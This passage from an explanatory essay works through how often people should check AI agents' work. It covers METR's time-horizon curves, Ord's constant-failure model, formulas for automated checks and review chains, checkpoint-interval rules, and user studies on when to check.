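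More agents may not add much on such jobs. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) found that parallel sub-agents passed only about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than a single agent, at up to 3.8 times the cost.

Whether the work of several agents counts as one unit or many depends more on how their results are combined than on how they divide the work. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, distinguish sub-agents that handle unrelated pieces, such as summaries of separate documents, from those that build one thing together or compete to find the best solution. Separate summaries are separate units, like the tickets. A jointly built program is one unit, and so is a competition, because the system keeps only one attempt.

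An agent that emails a client partway through a job is harder to classify. Suppose an accountant's agent is preparing a company's annual accounts. On the first day it emails the client an estimate of the tax bill, and on the third day it finishes the accounts, which the accountant then reviews. She can correct the accounts, but the client may already have spent money based on the estimate. It makes sense to count the unreviewed estimate and the reviewed accounts as two units. If the software holds the email until the accountant has approved everything, the job is one unit. If the agent sends the client a draft and waits for corrections, the client's review also counts as a human check.

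Some early messages hardly seem worth counting as units. For example, the agent can't unsend a note saying that the client's documents have arrived, but the client is unlikely to rely on it for anything in the accounts.

If an email to a client ends a unit, the accountant could make her agent's units smaller by letting it email clients more often, without supervising it any more closely. The time the agent runs between human checks is therefore worth recording along with the size of the unit.

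A monitoring agent has no final result. Suppose an agent watches the shop's orders for fraud, day and night. The job never finishes, so the unit is each decision to hold an order or let it through. Decisions to let orders through are easy to overlook because the agent sends no alert, but the shop relies on them when it ships the goods. Some agents run on a schedule, such as once an hour, and each run has a clear end. Whether a run is one unit or many depends on whether the orders in it are independent, as with the tickets.

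This works less well if the agent remembers what it has seen. Suppose it wrongly notes in March that an address is safe, and lets through fraudulent orders from there until June. Those decisions all depend on the same note, so they are not fully separate units. But it would be odd to call three months of monitoring a single unit when the shop relied on the results every day. We don't see a clean answer, but the most practical approach is probably to count each decision as a unit and have a person check the agent's memory separately. Undoing the damage is harder, because someone has to find every decision that relied on the bad note. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to roll back.

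## How success falls as the unit grows

Whether the gift-card shop asks for a one-line fix, a feature or an entirely new website, the agent will eventually report that it has finished. It can do this for a job of almost any size, but the result is right less often as the job gets larger. So the largest job an agent can complete has no definite size until someone states a success rate.

Human checks still determine how large the shop's units are. But to decide whether it could check less often, the shop needs to know how large a unit the agent gets right 50%, 80% or 99% of the time, and those sizes differ greatly.

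### Many steps in a row

The multiplication that gave the gift-card project's chance of success also works for the steps within a unit. Take a unit of n dependent steps that comes out right only if every step does. If each step is right with probability p once the earlier ones are, the n probabilities multiply to give the success rate of the whole unit:

S = p^n

Solving for n gives the longest unit that reaches a required success rate:

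n = log S / log p

For an agent that gets 99% of its steps right, rounding down to whole steps, this gives:

| Required success rate | Longest unit |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 68 steps |
| 80% | 22 steps |
| 90% | 10 steps |
| 99% | 1 step |

All four rows describe the same agent. If it made a tenth as many errors, each unit in the table would be about ten times as long.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Real errors often cluster. An agent may misunderstand the voucher software in one run and get ten fixes wrong, then get none wrong in the next. This clustering makes a perfect run more likely than p^n predicts from the average error rate. But an agent may make more errors late in a long run, when its record is full of old attempts. MAKER avoided this by starting each move with a fresh model call.

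The formula also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. A coding agent that runs the tests, sees a failure and repairs its code has made a mistake but can still complete the unit. If we count that step as a failure, p^n will underestimate the chance of completing the unit.

Another difficulty is that the number of steps depends on the method, as with the replace-all command. To compare different kinds of jobs, we need a measure of length that doesn't depend on how the agent does them.

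### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed at a stated rate. In its summary of the work, METR suggested that length matters because agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

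METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR uses an estimate.

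Each agent then attempts every task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates success to human time. If a task takes a person time t, the predicted success rate is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time. The value h is the 50% horizon, because a task of length h has a predicted success rate of 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The value β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

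To find the horizon for any success rate p, set S(t) equal to p. Then (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1, and so

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

The hours in these figures are hours of human work. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete successfully several times faster than people do, so a model with a 12-hour horizon does not need to run for 12 hours. A 45-minute turn in Claude Code could contain several hours of human work.

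The people METR times are also new to the task, more like a new hire or a freelancer than someone who knows the project. A programmer who had maintained the shop's voucher software for years might fix it in far less time than METR's method would estimate.

METR's newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The "working week" is presumably the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, the figure METR usually quotes.

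Horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. This figure is rough, since METR found that reasonable changes to its method could double an 80% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, is a better example because METR has examined its curve in detail. Its 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. For the agent to succeed four times in five instead of half the time, the shop has to give it jobs about a tenth as long.

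The long end of the curve is based on few tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those. It estimated the length of the other 26, and in its experience such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length about 80% of the time. Even the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 drops to about 7 if METR leaves out publicly available tasks. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

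### From the 50% figure to 99%

For many purposes a company would want to know the 99% horizon. In the gift-card project, the agent had to get about 99% of its fixes right to complete 90% of the features. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred has a faulty grader, even a perfect agent will score 99%.

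The formula still gives a horizon for p = 99%. For Opus 4.6, the 50% and 80% horizons imply a β of about 0.6. With that β, and with 1/p − 1 equal to 1/99, the formula gives a horizon of about 19 seconds.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model for METR's original data. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute again means a minute of human work. The success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

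S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life h of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. This is p^n with n counting minutes instead of steps. Ord found that this model fitted the data well and suggested that this is because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one fails the whole task. He left open whether the model would hold for other kinds of work.

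Under Ord's model, an agent with half-life h (the task length it completes 50% of the time) completes tasks of length h × log₂(1/p) with probability p. For p = 99%, that length is 1.45% of the half-life, or about 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. The two formulas start from the same 50% figure, but one gives a task length more than thirty times as long as the other.

Ord's model has one parameter, the half-life, so a system's 50% horizon also determines its 80% horizon. A 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes, but METR's fitted value is 1 hour 10 minutes, so Ord's model fits this system poorly. Choosing the half-life to match the 80% figure instead would give a third answer.

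Agents occasionally fail short tasks that should be very easy, and because METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on those tasks, a few such failures can flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. METR also tried a version with the same slope for every model, which predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the other alternatives it tried.

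Here is what each choice implies for Opus 4.6. The 99% column follows from the other two and from the shape of the curve:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's standard curve | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 19 seconds |
| METR's curve, same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 2 minutes |
| METR's curve, all tasks under 15 minutes passed | 9 h | about 2 h | 4 minutes |
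| Ord's model, matched to the 80% horizon | 3 h 37 min | 1 h 10 min | 3 minutes |
| Ord's model, matched to the 50% horizon | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 10 minutes |

The 50% horizons differ by a factor of about three, but the 99% horizons differ by a factor of more than thirty. With a 99% horizon of 19 seconds, the shop could trust the agent with little more than a single edit, while with one of 10 minutes it could probably hand over many small bug fixes.

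Smooth curves of this kind may also be wrong for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for an agent, cutting a half-hour fix into 2-minute pieces may do little to raise its success rate on each piece.

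So we can infer very little from a 50% horizon about how large a unit an agent can complete with high reliability. The only safe way to find out is to test the agent on tasks of that size, which takes many attempts. Even if the agent never failed, we would need 299 independent attempts to be 95% confident that its success rate was at least 99%.

### Is the failure rate really constant?

Tasks of similar length can differ widely in how hard they are for an AI system, so the risk of failure isn't the same for every minute of work. In 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

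Under Ord's model, each attempt at a task of exactly 2 hours 17 minutes would be a coin flip, so six attempts at one task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. The observed share was about two thirds, which is far too high for chance. Most of the uncertainty in GPT-5's success rate came from which task it got, and much less from luck during the attempt.

For the shop, this means that retrying a failed feature may be pointless even at a 50% success rate, because the agent may always fail at that feature. Multiplying success rates can also give the wrong answer when features are similar. If five features are unrelated and each has a 50% chance, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. But if they are near-copies, the agent may well pass all of them or fail all of them, and the chance of completing all five could be a third or more.

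Differences between tasks can also make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. If half the shop's jobs are easy, with a half-life of 40 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, the agent's overall success rate is 74% on one-hour jobs and 44% on eight-hour jobs. Someone who assumed a single half-life based on the 74% would predict 9% for the eight-hour jobs. Each kind of job follows Ord's model exactly, but the mixture does not, because nearly all the eight-hour jobs the agent completes are easy ones. Ord's explanation could therefore be right about what happens within a task even if his curve is wrong for a varied set of tasks.

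Success rates on real work flatten in the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length would square the success rate, and the second figure would be about 21%. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, while squaring 23% would give about 5%.

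This comparison is rough because the bands are wide and the durations are estimates. But success varied widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

The same data suggest that a benchmark horizon may not hold for other work. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. A projection from benchmarks is 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, by his estimate. Part of that gap arises because the benchmark times people who are new to the task, but Naam argues that this accounts for a factor of ten at most.

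*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary office work, found the flattest curve. It took more than 3,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, keeping those where a language model could plausibly save time. More than 40 models produced responses, and people with experience in the job rated each one from 1 to 9. A response counted as a success if a manager would find it at least "minimally sufficient" without edits. The preliminary results are based on more than 17,000 ratings.

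Longer tasks had lower success rates, but only slightly. Starting from a task with a 60% success rate, a task ten times as long would have the following success rate on each curve:

| Curve | Success rate on a task ten times as long |
| --- | --- |
| Workplace tasks (Mertens and colleagues) | 52% |
| METR's curve for Opus 4.6 | 28% |
| Constant failure rate | 0.6% |

The last row also shows the value of p^n for ten pieces that each succeed 60% of the time. The long workplace tasks evidently did not behave like chains of ten short ones. Perhaps their parts were easier than a typical short task, or the models could make some mistakes without spoiling the result. In either case, it would be wrong to forecast success on a long job by raising the success rate on separate short jobs to a power.

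Mertens and colleagues suggest that the curve may be steeper when more steps build on each other. A long report may take days because there is a lot to write, but one weak paragraph doesn't spoil the next. In debugging, an early mistake is much more likely to spoil later steps. Success clearly fell with length in about a quarter of the job families, in some cases quite steeply. In the others, the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero.

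The researchers' measures of success and length may account for some of the flatness. Raters estimated how long each task would take, and errors in those estimates tend to hide a real relationship. "Minimally sufficient" is also a lenient standard, and raters may miss more errors in long responses than in short ones. The mix of strong and weak models does not seem to explain the flatness, since the slope hardly changed when the researchers controlled for model and occupation.

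If the curve is that flat, making units smaller does little to improve reliability. Cutting a task to a tenth of its length would raise a 60% success rate only to about 67%. If the curve held far beyond the data, the models would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than a millionth of a second. No such task exists, so a company that needed 99% would have to choose different kinds of task, use a better model or add checks.

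A constant failure rate therefore seems a reasonable first guess for one chain of closely dependent steps, such as a long debugging job without effective checks. For a mixture of jobs, it predicts too steep a decline in success, and the error grows the further one extrapolates from the measured job length.

### Automated checks inside the unit

So far, p has been the chance that a step is right when the agent takes it. An automated check can change that number before the next step builds on the result. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for the success rate per step after checking:

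p' = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The symbols are:

- p: the chance that the step is right before the check
- c: the catch rate, or the chance that the check flags a wrong step
- r: the repair rate, or the chance that the agent then puts the flagged error right
- f: the false-alarm rate, or the chance that the check flags a correct step
- b: the breakage rate, or the chance that the agent damages a correct step while trying to "repair" it

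The first term covers correct steps, which stay correct unless the check flags them and the agent then breaks them. The second covers wrong steps, which become correct only if the check catches them and the agent repairs them.

Suppose the shop's agent gets 90% of its fixes right, and an automated check catches 80% of the bad ones, of which the agent repairs 90%. The check also flags 5% of the good fixes, and the agent breaks a fifth of those. Then

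p' = 0.9 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.2) + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.963

A feature that needs ten fixes would now come out right about 69% of the time instead of 35%.

Dastidar also measured these rates in one product, Leni, an AI business analyst made by his own company. When Leni's agent edits a spreadsheet, separate software recalculates the formulas, and a small model compares the results with the instruction. On 397 tasks from a spreadsheet benchmark, this check flagged 8 of the 40 wrong results, and the agent repaired 6 of those 8. It raised no false alarms on the 357 correct results. So c was 0.20, r was 0.75 and f was zero, though with this many tasks the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1%.

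The check therefore missed four errors in five, and it added only 1.5 percentage points to the final score of 91.25%. The instructions and tools around the model accounted for most of Leni's advantage over the bare model. If the shop's agent had a check this weak on every fix, its success rate per fix would rise from 90% to 91.5%, and the ten-fix feature would come out right 41% of the time. (Dastidar measured the rates on whole tasks, so applying them to single fixes is only an illustration.)

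With no false alarms, a check removes a share cr of the errors. The unit that an agent can complete at a given success rate then becomes about 1/(1 − cr) times as long, if the errors are rare and independent. Leni's check had a cr of 0.15, which would make the unit about 18% longer. To make it ten times as long, the check and repair together would have to remove 90% of the errors. MAKER's voting removed almost all errors, but its steps had answers that software could easily compare.

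Checking does harm when it breaks more correct steps than it repairs wrong ones:

pfb > (1 − p)cr

A better agent makes this more likely, because there are more correct steps to break and fewer errors to catch. Suppose a check has Leni's catch and repair rates, but flags 5% of correct fixes, and the agent breaks a tenth of those. If the agent gets 90% of its fixes right without the check, the check raises that to about 91%. If the agent gets 99% right, the check lowers that to about 98.7%, and the ten-fix feature comes out right 87% of the time instead of 90%. The check starts to do harm when the agent gets more than about 97% right. A company that keeps the same checks when it upgrades its model could therefore make the new model's work worse.

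The catch rate depends on whether the check and the agent make the same mistakes, though the formula treats it as fixed. When Dastidar gave the comparison to the model that had edited the spreadsheet, the number of rescued tasks fell from 6 to 2. That was a single run, and the small model had also been specially trained for the job, so the result doesn't show that independence alone made the difference. But if the shop's agent misunderstands how vouchers expire and then writes its own tests, the tests will repeat the mistake and pass, and running them forty times won't raise the catch rate.

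## How much work is worth leaving unchecked

The shop's agent may be able to build the whole gift-card feature alone, but the shop may still do better to check the work halfway through. The size of the unit the agent can complete depends on the success rate the shop requires. In deciding how large a unit to allow, the shop should also consider how much harm a failure would do and how much of someone's time a check takes.

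### Probability times cost

Industrial trainers had a similar problem in the 1960s. To design training for operators in steel and petrochemical plants, they used hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a job into goals and subgoals. An analyst can divide "start the pump" into opening a valve and pressing a switch, then divide opening the valve into finding it and turning it, and could continue indefinitely. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) gives the stopping rule that Annett and Duncan published in 1967, which is to stop dividing when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure is acceptable.

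Annett's rule is meant for deciding how finely to describe a job, but it also works well for deciding how often to supervise one. Suppose the agent gets 90% of its voucher fixes right, and a bad fix costs the shop £50. The expected loss is £5 per fix. Suppose it also gets 99.5% of its changes to the customer database right, but a bad change costs £20,000. The expected loss is then £100 per change, so the shop should check the database changes more closely, even though the agent is much more reliable at them.

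Annett admits that analysts often have to estimate both numbers. For rare disasters the estimates may be little better than guesses, because the shop may never have had one.

The rule also leaves open who judges the loss acceptable. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people's time for verifying work becomes the scarce resource once AI makes the work cheap. A firm can then gain by using unverified work while other people bear part of the risk. If the shop's agent leaks customers' addresses, the customers may lose more than the shop does. The unit that minimises the shop's own costs may therefore be too long once customers' losses are counted.

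The rule also leaves out the cost of a check. If reviewing a voucher fix takes £15 of a programmer's time, the shop would spend that to avoid an expected loss of £5. It would do better to review several fixes together, if one review could cover them all.

### One review for a whole chain

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, built an economic model around that possibility. They treat a job as a fixed sequence of steps, each of which a firm can handle in one of three ways:

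- Manual: a person does the step without AI.
- Augmented: the AI does the step, and a person reviews the result.
- Automated: the AI does the step and passes the result straight to its own next step.

A chain is a run of automated steps that ends in an augmented one. In one of their examples, a data scientist defines a business question herself. The AI then fetches the data, analyses it and drafts a report. She reviews the report and presents the findings. The three middle steps form a chain, which is a unit task with a final review. (These steps are larger than the single tool calls we have called steps, but the arithmetic works the same way at either size.)

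If the person rejects the result, the AI tries the whole chain again. Let t be the time she needs to prompt the AI and review one attempt, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the chances that the AI gets each step right. The chain succeeds with a probability equal to their product, ∏q. The average number of attempts is 1/∏q, so her expected time is

t / ∏q

The time t depends only on the last step, because she reviews only that step's result. Adding an earlier step lowers the chance of success but doesn't lengthen the review.

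This can make it worthwhile to give the AI a step that a person does better. Suppose the data scientist can fetch the data herself in 10 minutes. Having the AI fetch it and checking the result would take her 12 minutes per attempt and work 90% of the time, for an average of about 13 minutes, so she should keep the step if it is considered alone. The analysis takes her 10 minutes per attempt to prompt and review, and the AI gets it right 95% of the time. If she fetches the data and the AI analyses it, she spends about 20.5 minutes in total. If the AI does both steps in a chain, she spends 10/(0.9 × 0.95), or about 11.7 minutes, because she no longer has to deal with the data separately.

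The saving depends on her being able to spot data errors in the analysis. If the AI fetches last year's sales by mistake, the charts may still look reasonable, and she would notice the mistake only by checking the data too.

The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues give an example in which each step takes a person 5 units of time to do, or 1 unit to prompt and review if the AI does it. The AI always succeeds at the easy half of the steps but succeeds at the hard half only 10% of the time, so it is fastest for the person to do the hard ones. If easy and hard steps alternate in a ten-step job, the job takes 30 units because each easy step needs its own review. If the five easy steps come first, one review covers them all and the job takes 26.

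For the same reason, better AI can lengthen units in jumps. In another example, a job has one hard step and one easy one. The firm gives the AI only the easy step until the AI's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches about 0.77, by which point AI has cut the cost of the job from 18 to about 12.5. Above that quality, chaining both steps is cheaper, and at 0.9 the job costs only about 4. A company's agents might improve for a year without giving it any reason to check them less often, and then one more improvement might make much longer units worthwhile.

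### Evidence from 872 occupations

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the model on a catalogue of about 18,000 tasks in 872 US occupations. Human raters in an earlier study had judged which of the tasks AI could speed up. Anthropic's data on Claude conversations indicated which tasks people were using AI for, with usable labels for 2,347 tasks. The catalogue does not put an occupation's tasks in order, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini do it.

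Tasks done with AI tend to come one after another. The average run of these tasks was 1.45 tasks long, clearly longer than in 1,000 versions of the data with the task order shuffled.

The second finding is that people used AI for more tasks in occupations where the AI-suitable ones were closer together. This was true among firefighting supervisors, sales engineers and history teachers, who each have 25 tasks in the catalogue, 32% of which AI could speed up. It also held across all occupations when the researchers counted tasks that need extra software as suitable, but it was not statistically clear under their stricter definition.

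Third, they compared similar tasks in different occupations. If people used AI for the task just before or after a given task, they were about 12 percentage points more likely to use it for that task too. The difference shrank to between 4 and 6 points when the researchers compared tasks within the same group of occupations or the same type of activity. After those adjustments, using AI for a task two places away made almost no difference.

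All of this fits the model, but it is indirect evidence for chains. AI may suit neighbouring tasks because they resemble each other, whether or not anyone chains them. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They also did not observe whether a person reviewed the work between tasks, which determines whether two tasks formed one unit. An average run of 1.45 tasks means that more than half of the runs were a single task, so long chains were rare in the period the data cover.

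### The length that takes the least review time

Demirer and colleagues do not give a general formula for the best chain length, but a simplified version of their model has one. The derivation is ours, and it makes four assumptions:

- Every step succeeds with the same probability q, independently of the others.
- A review takes the same time t however long the chain is.
- The agent can start again as often as necessary, and a failed attempt costs nothing except the review.
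- The reviewer never accepts a bad result or rejects a good one.

A chain of k steps then takes t/q^k of the reviewer's time. Dividing by k gives the time per finished step:

C(k) = t / (k × q^k)

To find the lowest point, take the logarithm, which is ln t − ln k − k ln q, and set its derivative with respect to k to zero:

−1/k − ln q = 0, so k = 1/(−ln q)

For an agent that gets 95% of its steps right, k is 19.5. Chains of 19 and 20 steps in fact tie exactly. With a review that takes 10 minutes, the formula gives:

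| Steps in the chain | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average number of reviews | Review time per finished step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 1.05 | 10.5 minutes |
| 5 | 77% | 1.3 | 2.6 minutes |
| 10 | 60% | 1.7 | 1.7 minutes |
| 20 | 36% | 2.8 | 1.4 minutes |
| 40 | 13% | 7.8 | 1.9 minutes |

At the best length, the agent fails almost two times in three, but the reviewer still spends only about 28 minutes on 20 finished steps. Checking every step separately would take her three and a half hours.

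A chain of the best length succeeds about 37% of the time whatever the per-step success rate q, because q^k equals 1/e when the number of steps k is 1/(−ln q). An agent that gets 99% of its steps right should have chains of about 100 steps, and those would fail as often as a less reliable agent's chains at their shorter best length. A company that only wants to save review time would therefore use a more reliable agent to run longer units, and their success rate would not improve.

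The table also shows that the exact length matters little. A chain of 10 steps takes about 20% more review time per step than a chain of 20, and it succeeds 60% of the time. Since the assumptions mostly favour long chains, the shop has good reason to choose the shorter one.

### When the assumptions fail

Review time usually grows with the amount of work. If a review takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for each step, the best length for the same agent falls from about 20 steps to 10. If review time is entirely proportional to the work, long chains save no review time, and the reviewer should check each step separately so that she never has to reread good work because of a later error.

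Unlimited retries are no help on jobs that the agent fails every time, as GPT-5 did with some of METR's tasks.

Missed errors are a bigger problem for the formula. If we count only review time, a careless reviewer looks efficient, because the retries end as soon as she accepts a result. Suppose she catches 65% of bad results, as participants did with the better type of summary in the web-browsing study. With 20-step chains, about 39% of the results she accepts will be bad. To choose a sensible chain length, we have to count the harm from those bad results as well as her time.

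Say that each bad result she accepts later takes 30 minutes to put right for every step it contains, while a review still takes 10 minutes. The total time per accepted step is then:

| Steps in the chain | Review | Putting bad results right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.3 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 10.9 minutes |
| 4 | 2.8 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| 10 | 1.4 minutes | 5.7 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
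| 20 | 0.9 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 12.4 minutes |

The best length is now 4 steps instead of 20, and a 20-step chain is worse than checking every step. The 30-minute figure is invented, and a larger one would make the best chain even shorter. The calculation also assumes she is as good at finding errors in long results as in short ones, which seems optimistic.

The formula doesn't work for irreversible actions, because a failed attempt then does more harm than wasting a review. A 20-step chain takes 2.8 attempts on average. If each attempt emails the shop's customers, they will get about three emails, and all but the last will come from attempts that the reviewer rejected. Saving review time doesn't make up for that. The unit has to end before the email goes out, or the software has to hold the email until the reviewer approves the result, as Atomix does.

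### The checkpoint rule from computing

Computer engineers have a well-known answer to a closely related problem. A program that runs for days on a large computer would lose everything if the machine failed, so it regularly saves enough information to restart from that point. Each save, called a checkpoint, takes time, so saving too often slows the program down, but saving too rarely means losing a lot of work at each failure.

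In 1974 Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, proposed a formula for the best interval:

interval = √(2 × C × M)

Here C is the time a checkpoint takes and M is the average time between failures. Suppose an agent waits 6 minutes for each check and makes a serious mistake about once every 5 hours (300 minutes). The formula then gives √(2 × 6 × 300) = 60 minutes of work between checks.

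*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains why this works. Checking takes up a share C/T of the time, where C is the length of a check and T is the interval between checks. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so failures waste about T/(2M), where M is the mean time between failures. The total is lowest when the two shares are equal. If each is 10% with hourly checks, the total is 20%. Checking every 30 minutes or every 2 hours raises it to 25%, so an interval that is off by a factor of two adds little waste here as well.

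Under this rule, making the agent four times as reliable only doubles the interval between checks, whereas the chain formula would make it about four times as long. The results differ because the chain formula includes only the reviewer's time, while Young's formula also includes the agent's lost work. Young's formula therefore suits a team that is waiting for the feature or paying heavily for the agent's running time, and the chain formula suits one whose programmers' time is the main constraint.

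Several of the rule's assumptions don't fit agents well. A crashed computer stops at once, but an agent that has misunderstood how vouchers expire keeps working until somebody notices. The 2013 paper found that a delay in noticing errors hardly changes the best interval, as long as the delay is short compared with the time between errors. But if people notice the agent's errors only when they check, a longer interval also means a longer delay, and a mistake spoils the whole interval instead of half of it. The waste becomes C/T + T/M, and the best interval is √(C × M), or about 42 minutes in the example.

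*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2015) points out that the formula also works only when the interval is much shorter than the time between failures. It is therefore not useful for an agent that fails about as often as people check it.

*Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) adds that the derivation assumes every checkpoint takes the same time, and that it is an open question whether the formula is accurate when a program's tasks vary. An agent's work varies at least as much, since a programmer can read a one-line fix in seconds but may need an hour for a feature.

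Finally, a checkpoint saves the work whether or not it is correct. A human reviewer has to check it, and if the reviewer misses an error, the agent's next restart will begin from a version that contains it.

### An experiment on when to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a similar model for AI agents, starting from how people deal with errors. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents for jobs such as booking travel and editing images. Seven of the eight disliked seeing the work only at the end. But checking every step was no better, and one participant would rather have done the job herself.

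Most participants noticed problems by looking at the result. They then went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

The model adds up the expected time for these stages and chooses the checks that minimize the total. Suppose that inspecting one step takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 10, and that the agent makes an error at step 2 of a 16-step job. If the user checks after step 4, the agent has to redo three steps, which takes 30 seconds. If she checks only at the end, it has to redo fifteen, which takes 150 seconds. In this model, unlike in the chain formula, the agent can keep the correct steps before the error.

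The model places checks by working backwards from the end of the job, finding the best next check from each possible starting point. It puts more checks around riskier steps. In a 16-step job where every step is equally reliable, it places a check after almost every step when the agent gets 70% of steps right, and a single check at the end when the agent gets 99% right.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, using a simulated agent so that everyone faced comparable errors. The agent filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in jobs of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of job twice, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end.

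| | Change in total time with the model's checks |
| --- | --- |
| All jobs | −14% (229 seconds instead of 265) |
| Shopping | −17% |
| Image editing | −7% |
| Cooking game | −16% |
| Early errors | −29% |
| Errors in the middle | −2% |
| Late errors | +4.5% |

The benefit came almost entirely from early errors. When an error came late, there was little work to redo, so the earlier checks were mostly wasted. People spent more time checking in total, but each check was 38% quicker because they had to consider only the most recent steps. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the model's checks.

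The saving in ordinary use could be smaller or larger than 14%. Each paired run contained an error, but at the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would contain none, and extra checks would only add time to those. Other runs would contain several errors, and early checks would help more there. Participants also knew they were in a study of errors and had nothing else to do while the agent worked. Each check would be more disruptive for someone who had to leave another job to do it.

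The researchers also simulated schedules that gave each step a fixed chance of being followed by a check. The model did only slightly better than the best of these random schedules, which used the same number of checks. If steps are about equally risky, choosing roughly the right number of checks seems to matter more than placing them precisely.

Participants judged risk differently from the model, wanting more checks on important jobs such as planning a trip and fewer on jobs they thought easy, such as shopping for groceries. Yet the simulated agent made the most errors per step when shopping. Wanting more checks on important jobs was still reasonable, because the model measures only time. In the model, a wrongly booked flight would add only a few minutes of work, even if the airline charged for the change. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include money and risk, and that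 high-stakes actions should perhaps always require a check, however accurate the agent is.

### No single interval suits every run

All of these rules need an estimate of how often the agent fails, and that varies from one run to the next. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how much this variation matters for coding agents, using 300 software issues from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark in the same family as SWE-bench Verified. An agent running GPT-5-mini first tried every issue without help and resolved 145. It then tried all 300 again while a stronger model, GPT-5.2, inspected its work at fixed intervals and gave it advice.

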